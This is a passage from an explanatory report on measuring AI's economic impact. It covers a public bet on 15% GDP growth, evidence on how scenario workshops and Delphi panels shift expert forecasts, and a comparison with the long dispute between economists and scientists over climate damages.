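Falling prices also make AI's contribution to growth hard to measure. The newsletter *Import AI 459* reports an estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, roughly 0.8% of GDP, and that its output was growing by 2,600% a year, or 27-fold, after adjusting for quality. If the price per unit fell by 95% in the same year, revenue would grow by only 35% (27 × 0.05 = 1.35). Measured growth therefore depends on how statisticians adjust AI prices for quality. If households bought everything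 the sector makes, a full adjustment could add 3 percentage points or more to measured American growth without any change in the amount spent.

Researchers can supplement GDP by asking people how much money they would want to give up a free service for a month, which puts a value on things that have no price. They can also track hours worked or the energy that data centres use.

Investment shows what companies expect. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper in which Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by about 170% to justify the industry's spending plans. GDP in 2030 would then be 5% higher, or up to 58% higher with further productivity booms. However, companies may be overbuilding because each fears that a rival will win the whole market.

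Layoff announcements are even less reliable, because a manager may prefer to blame AI when the real reason is weak sales. According to the same brief, American employers blamed AI for about 40% of layoffs in May 2026, compared with 4.5% in 2025, but total employment grew that month.

### Britain's AI Economics Institute

Much of the data that would settle the argument belongs to private companies. A firm knows which tasks it has given to AI and what happened to the people who used to do them, but a national survey may record only whether the firm uses AI. The British government has set up an AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, to collect better evidence and build models and scenarios for the whole economy.

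The Windfall Trust reports that more than thirty firms, including BT, Rolls-Royce and Accenture, have agreed to share data on AI in their workplaces. The institute also takes over a data partnership with LinkedIn. It planned to form a working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies by the end of June 2026. It will employ outside economists alongside civil servants and pay for external research.

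If outside researchers can use the data, an economist and an AI policy expert could test their claims on the same firms. But firms that volunteer are probably keener on AI than most. If AI saves them 10% of working time and they employ 5% of the workforce, that is only 0.5% of working time nationally. The institute would need data from reluctant firms to learn about the other 95% of the workforce.

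### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, six months of argument about definitions might have followed a social media exchange between Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill. They and three others agreed on a bet within about two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. One side wins if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, and the other wins if it doesn't. There are three separate bets:

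| Bets on 15% growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The terms specify the official data series and rule out several ways of winning on a technicality. Growth counts only from the previous peak, which must be at least a year old. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 88 in a recession and recovered to 102 a year later, it would have grown by 16% but be only 2% above its peak, so the bet would continue. If statisticians include AI systems in the population, only humans will count for the bet. The amounts rise with inflation. If MacAskill wins, Moll pays a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has put money aside, so the bet relies on the participants' reputations.

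The odds are 4 to 1. Someone who bets $1 on fast growth wins $4 with probability *p* and loses $1 otherwise, and breaks even when

4 × p = 1 × (1 − p), so p = 20%

People who put the chance above 20% therefore have reason to take MacAskill's side of the bet, and people who put it below 20% have reason to take Moll's. If MacAskill's probability is 30% and Moll's is 2%, MacAskill expects to gain 0.3 × $40,000 − 0.7 × $10,000 = $5,000, and Moll expects to gain 0.98 × $10,000 − 0.02 × $40,000 = $9,000. Both can accept the bet because they disagree, and neither needs to believe that the chance is 20%.

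The break-even probability also changes if money is worth less to people once a boom has made everyone rich. If each dollar won is then worth half as much, a bet on fast growth makes sense only for someone who puts its probability above 33%. The odds are therefore only a rough guide to what the participants believe.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. The stakes may have grown by November, though the odds are the same as in August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) puts Moll's stake at $80,000 against $20,000, and names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson as supporters of opposite sides.

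*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet with a different safeguard. Matthew Barnett, who worked on GATE, wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. The energy condition would help Barnett if AI transformed the economy in ways that GDP didn't capture.

Growth is currently far below either threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) reports American growth of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Musk has endorsed a prediction that the economy will repeatedly double in the 2030s, but he guesses that growth in 2027 will be only a little over 3.3%. These figures are therefore no reason to abandon a forecast that the boom will start around 2030.

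The bet also separates only some of the people in the dispute. An economist who expects 2% growth and an AI researcher who expects 10% should both take Moll's side. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year, but if the population grows by 0.5%, GDP per person grows by only 14.4%. Even if GDP per person grew by 14% in each of the next seven years, making Americans two and a half times as rich, MacAskill would owe Moll $10,000.

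## Evidence on whether structured exercises change expert opinion

The workshops and debates about AI can't show how much they changed anyone's opinion. Threshold 2030 has no forecasts from before the event, and the 2022 persuasion tournament had no comparison group that answered twice without taking part in the discussions. Researchers in other fields have tested some of the same techniques more carefully, though often on students.

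### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than did those who imagined Carter winning. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can picture it.

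Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds report that later experiments found the same effect when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. According to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), merely naming an outcome makes it seem more likely, and imagining or explaining the outcome before judging it strengthens the effect.

Scenario workshops ask people to imagine a future in detail, which may make it seem more likely. An economist who spends a day describing a world with 40% unemployment might raise her estimate of its probability from 5% to 10% without learning anything new. An organiser who hoped to narrow the gap between economists and AI researchers would then mistake the effect of a vivid story for success. The same effect could also influence AI researchers, some of whom have been imagining transformative AI for years.

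### Working through several scenarios

Using several scenarios might correct this, because each makes a different future easy to picture. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios change how sure people are of their forecasts. People are usually overconfident, and they also tend to find a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. If very capable AI, fast adoption and mass unemployment are independent and each has a 50% chance, a story with all three has only a 12.5% chance, but it may feel more plausible than any of them alone. Schoemaker thought that scenarios reduce overconfidence through this second error, because a convincing story gets people to take seriously an outcome they had ruled out.

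In one experiment, MBA students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite among psychology students, who became more confident than a control group. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes both experiments and reports three new ones, with experts instead of students.

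| Experiment | Participants | Control group | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students forecasting profit margins, market shares and the like | no | lower |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | psychology students forecasting murder rates, world population and the like | yes | higher |
| Phadnis and colleagues | executives, planners and other transport experts | no | unchanged |

Phadnis and colleagues worked with American transport agencies that had to choose investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, railways and ports. A few days before each workshop, the experts said which investments they favoured and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of several scenarios. Experts with the same scenario spent the morning discussing it and voting on the investments, then answered the questions again. In the afternoon they heard from the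 groups with other scenarios and answered a third time.

At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements (69%) differed between the first and last questionnaires, but average confidence only went from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed. These percentages may overstate the effect of the exercises. The questionnaires asked for a recommendation and a level of confidence, and many people would give slightly different answers a week later without taking part, though only a control group could show how many.

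The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the morning session at the port, 47% of all changed judgements had become more favourable to the investment, compared with 63% for investments that the expert's own group had voted useful in its scenario. For investments the group had voted wasteful, 69% of changed judgements had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Working through a single scenario therefore shifted the changes towards the group's vote by about 16 percentage points in both cases. Part of this shift may come from the group's discussion rather than the scenario, because the experts had just voted together on the same investments.

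Experts who were certain beforehand changed the smallest share of their judgements, 37% compared with 71% overall. Economists who are sure that growth will stay near 2%, and AI researchers who are sure that it won't, may be similarly unlikely to change their minds.

At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between rigid and flexible ways of investing. The share of answers favouring the most rigid option fell from 65% to 50% after the experts had seen several scenarios. This may be the most useful of the results for AI policy, because it suggests that scenarios can make people keener on plans that adapt, such as income support that expands as jobs disappear, even if they don't become any less sure of their forecasts.

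Phadnis and colleagues didn't follow up to see how long any of these changes lasted.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to draw on a group's knowledge without the problems of a meeting, where people may defer to the most senior or most talkative person. Its four essential features are anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary.

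Panellists first answer a questionnaire privately. The organiser then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of answers. Panellists outside that range may have to give reasons, which the organiser passes on without names. Everyone then answers again. After two or three rounds, the median or mean of the last answers becomes the group's forecast. An economist can raise her growth forecast from 2% to 4% without any colleague knowing.

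Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that compared the method's accuracy with that of simpler ones:

| Delphi compared with | More accurate | Less accurate | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average of people who don't interact | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| an ordinary meeting | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Of the twelve favourable studies in the top row, five found clear gains and seven found gains that were small, inconsistent or limited to certain conditions. Most of the subjects were students, who often answered almanac questions, such as what the diameter of Jupiter is. Another study, not in the table, found that Delphi panels did better than meetings on almanac questions but worse on forecasts.

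Rowe and Wright also ran an experiment to test what the feedback should contain. Some panellists saw the group's average, some saw other people's reasons without the average, and some got no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes, which didn't tend to improve accuracy. Reasons can give people new information, while seeing an average puts pressure on them to conform.

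In a 1971 study, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds when the questions came from their own field, and less accurate when they didn't. Rowe and Wright recommend panels of 5 to 20 people whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. For a question about AI and growth, which is partly outside everyone's field, that would mean including both economists and AI researchers.

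#### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Answers in a Delphi panel generally move closer together over the rounds, whether or not they get more accurate. Suppose that five panellists forecast growth for a year in which it turns out to be 8%:

| | Answers | Range | Mean | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2, 3, 4, 9, 12 | 10 points | 6% | 2 points |
| Round 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4% | 4 points |

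A panel can become less accurate as it reaches consensus. Suppose everyone moves to the median of the first round, including two people who expected fast growth and whose information had made the first average more accurate. The panel could lose that information and double its error while reaching perfect consensus. Something like this happened in two of the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, where panels became less accurate on seven of eight questions in one study and three of four in the other.

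Rowe and Wright advise against adding rounds to force agreement when panellists have fundamental reasons for disagreeing. An organiser of a panel of economists and AI researchers could report each profession's median and reasons separately, so that the larger group's answers don't obscure the smaller group's.

Face-to-face deliberation carries the same danger. Howard and Sylvan (2021), in *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, cite research finding that deliberating groups forecast about as well as their average member and worse than their best ones. They also report criticism that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which thousands of scientists review climate research for the United Nations, has tended to reach cautious conclusions because so many people have to accept them. Sea levels, for example, have risen at about the top of the range the panel projected.

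### Thirty years of dispute over climate damages

Economists have been through a similar dispute with another profession, over how much global warming will cost. The economist William Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 experts about it. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists and five were natural scientists. He asked each for a low, a middle and a high estimate of the loss of world output under several warming scenarios. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, list the answers of the 18 who completed this part. These are the averages of the middle estimates:

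| Warming by 2090 | Natural scientists | Environmental economists | Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 13.0% | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| 6°C | 38.5% | 13.3% | 3.9% |

Natural scientists expected losses from warming nine or ten times as large as mainstream economists did. Like the forecasts about AI that Karger and colleagues collected, these were conditional. They assumed a given amount of warming, so disagreement about how much the planet will warm can't explain the gap.

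However, the samples were tiny. Roughgarden and Schneider's averages for natural scientists all match the answers of the same two people, who expected 3°C of warming to reduce output by 21% and 5%. The averages for environmental economists match the answers of three people, who expected losses of 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. So the economist who expected a 16.3% loss accounts for most of the difference between environmental and mainstream economists.

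Some of the gap also came from disagreement about what to count. People who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, such as the loss of species. Economists and AI researchers have a similar problem with benefits of AI that GDP does not measure.

#### What happened to the outliers

Nordhaus used the survey to test DICE, his model of the climate and the economy, but left out the three highest and three lowest answers. This is a standard way to keep a few extreme answers from dominating an average. Here it removed every natural scientist's answer and lowered the average estimated loss at 3°C of warming from 3.6% to 1.8%. Karger and colleagues counted all growth above 10% as 10%, which had a similar but milder effect.

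DICE originally assumed that 3°C of warming would cost 1.33% of world output. When Roughgarden and Schneider used the natural scientists' previously excluded estimates, the model's recommended carbon taxes were about six times as high. Running both sets of estimates through the same model quantified how much the disagreement mattered for policy, but it gave neither side a reason to change its estimate.

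Combining models didn't resolve the disagreement about climate damage either. From 2010 the American government averaged estimates from three models to price the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Howard and Sylvan (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, report that the models' estimated losses from 3°C of warming ranged from roughly nothing to about 2.4% of output. All three relied on damage studies from the 1990s, so the average still reflected the opinions of that decade.

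#### Repeated surveys

New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity has surveyed economists who publish on climate change three times. The first survey, in 2009, mostly measured broad agreement. NYU School of Law's *Institute for Policy Integrity survey shows top economists agree on climate change* reports that 84% thought greenhouse gases endangered important parts of the economy. The 2015 survey, which 365 economists took, included a question almost identical to Nordhaus's.

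| 3°C of warming by 2090 | Nordhaus's experts, 1994 | Economists, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of world output, median | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Loss of world output, mean | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Chance of losing 25% or more, median | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance of losing 25% or more, mean | 4.8% | 22% |

By 2015, the average economist in the sample expected losses not far below the 13% that natural scientists expected in 1994. Only economists who had published on climate change took part in 2015, and people who expect large damage may be more likely to choose that subject, so the figure does not show that economists had changed their minds. Economists who had published in general economics journals expected an average loss of 7.1%, compared with 11.5% for those in environmental journals. No published comparison follows the same people from 1994 to 2015.

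In the 2021 survey, nearly 80% of the 738 economists who took part said they had become more concerned about climate change over the previous five years. They most often gave extreme weather as the reason, followed by new research. Yet their estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming was about 5%, no higher than the median in 2015. They may have become more concerned because they expected more warming, or because of feelings that a damage estimate doesn't measure. Similarly, an economist who says she worries more about AI than she used to may not have changed her growth forecast.

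#### A smaller gap that hasn't closed

For *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) surveyed several hundred economists and climate scientists about the chance of very large losses, and used their answers to calculate what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs the world. Economists' answers implied about $170 and climate scientists' about $300 or more, when the government's figure was roughly $40. The professions differed by a factor of less than two, which suggests that the ninefold gap of 1994 had shrunk, although the two surveys asked different questions and aren't directly comparable. Individual answers still varied enormously.

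Reviews of the evidence on climate damages have exposed mistakes but have not ended the disagreement. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) tried to reproduce an earlier review of damage estimates and found many errors, leaving 36 usable estimates from 27 studies. More recently, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published in *Nature* a much-cited estimate of large damages by mid-century. The institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) describes how they reworked their analysis after other scientists criticised it. *Nature* retracted the original paper in December 2025.

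In 2017, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended asking experts about future emissions and economic growth, but advised caution about relying on expert opinion to estimate climate damages.

The dispute continued in 2026. According to the University of Exeter, a report drawing on the judgement of more than 60 climate scientists finds that economic models increasingly understate the risk, because their assumptions break down at higher levels of warming. Carbon Tracker (2026), a think tank that worked on the report, quotes a complaint that climate scientists never got to assess the assumptions in economists' papers. After more than thirty years of surveys, models and reviews, the professions have moved closer on damages but still disagree.

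### Where the comparison with AI fails

Economists and climate scientists at least agree on how to measure warming, and the IPCC publishes agreed ranges for how much to expect. AI has no such agreed measure, and the closest is METR's time horizon. But it covers mostly software tasks, and people disagree about what it implies for nursing or construction.

Climate economists also have more data on the effects of warming than economists who study AI have on the effects of automation. Countries have hot and cold years, so researchers can measure how output responds to temperature, although they have no data from a world 3°C warmer. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do most of the work. Economists can study firms that adopt today's AI, but those firms provide only weak evidence about such a large change.

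People at AI companies may also gain financially when others believe in a boom, which gives economists a reason to discount their forecasts that doesn't apply to glaciologists' forecasts.

Many disputed claims about AI can be tested sooner than those about climate damage because they concern the next few years. Some AI forecasts from 2022 have already turned out wrong, whereas somebody who forecast the damage from 3°C of warming by 2090 won't live to see the result. If extreme weather did most to change climate economists' views, visible changes in employment or research could do the same for views on AI, and sooner.

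### How to test an exercise properly

A proper test would randomly assign economists and AI policy experts to an exercise or a control group. Both groups would give forecasts at the start and end, so that the organisers don't credit the exercise with changes caused by news about AI.

Suppose the question is how likely American growth is to exceed 10% in some year before 2040. The results might look like this:

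| | Economists, before and after | AI policy experts, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10% → 14% | 30% → 28% | 20 → 14 points |
| Control group | 10% → 12% | 30% → 29% | 20 → 17 points |

The gap shrank by 6 points among people who attended the workshop and by 3 points among those who didn't. The workshop therefore narrowed it by 3 points, half the effect its organisers would have reported without a control group.

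Detecting an effect of 3 points takes a large sample. With 100 people in each of the four cells and a standard deviation of 10 points in individual changes, the standard error of the result is 10 × √(4/100) = 2 points, so a 3-point effect could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 178 people per cell, or roughly 710 in all, and more if people in the same workshop influence each other. Karger and colleagues got only 147 completed surveys, so a realistic test would have to be designed to detect bigger effects or combine each person's answers to many questions.

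Random assignment could also help show whether good arguments or vivid stories change participants' minds. Half of the workshop groups could work through a future with fast AI progress and the other half through one with slow progress. If each half came out thinking its own scenario more likely, that would be the effect Carroll found. A further group could exchange anonymous written reasons, as in the Delphi method, without working through a scenario. If that narrowed the gap as much as a workshop did, organisers could avoid the expense of travel and hotels.

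Each time, participants should forecast AI progress and its effect on growth separately, as in Karger and colleagues' survey, because changing their minds about only one may barely change the overall forecast. They should answer privately, so that nobody shifts their answers towards the group's out of politeness.

The organisers would ask everyone again six months later. By then, a change of opinion prompted by a vivid story might have faded, while one prompted by a good argument might have lasted or even grown as the person thought about it. People drop out between rounds, and those who found the exercise pointless may leave first. Paying most of the fee for the final answers would help reduce dropout.

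Finally, the forecasts need scoring, since people can converge on a wrong answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. An economist who raises her probability from 10% to 30% improves her score from 0.81 to 0.49 if the event occurs, but worsens it from 0.01 to 0.09 if it doesn't. A single question is too little evidence of accuracy, so participants would need to forecast dozens that can be settled within a year or two, such as whether the share of hospitals using AI for a given task, or the time needed to approve a drug, will pass a set level.

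Forecasts of growth in 2050 can't be scored for decades, and forecasts that assume rapid AI progress can't be scored at all if progress turns out slow. Short-term questions would show whether an exercise makes people better at forecasting AI's early effects. It is harder to tell whether those people would also be better at predicting an economy run largely by machines, because their track record would predate such an economy.
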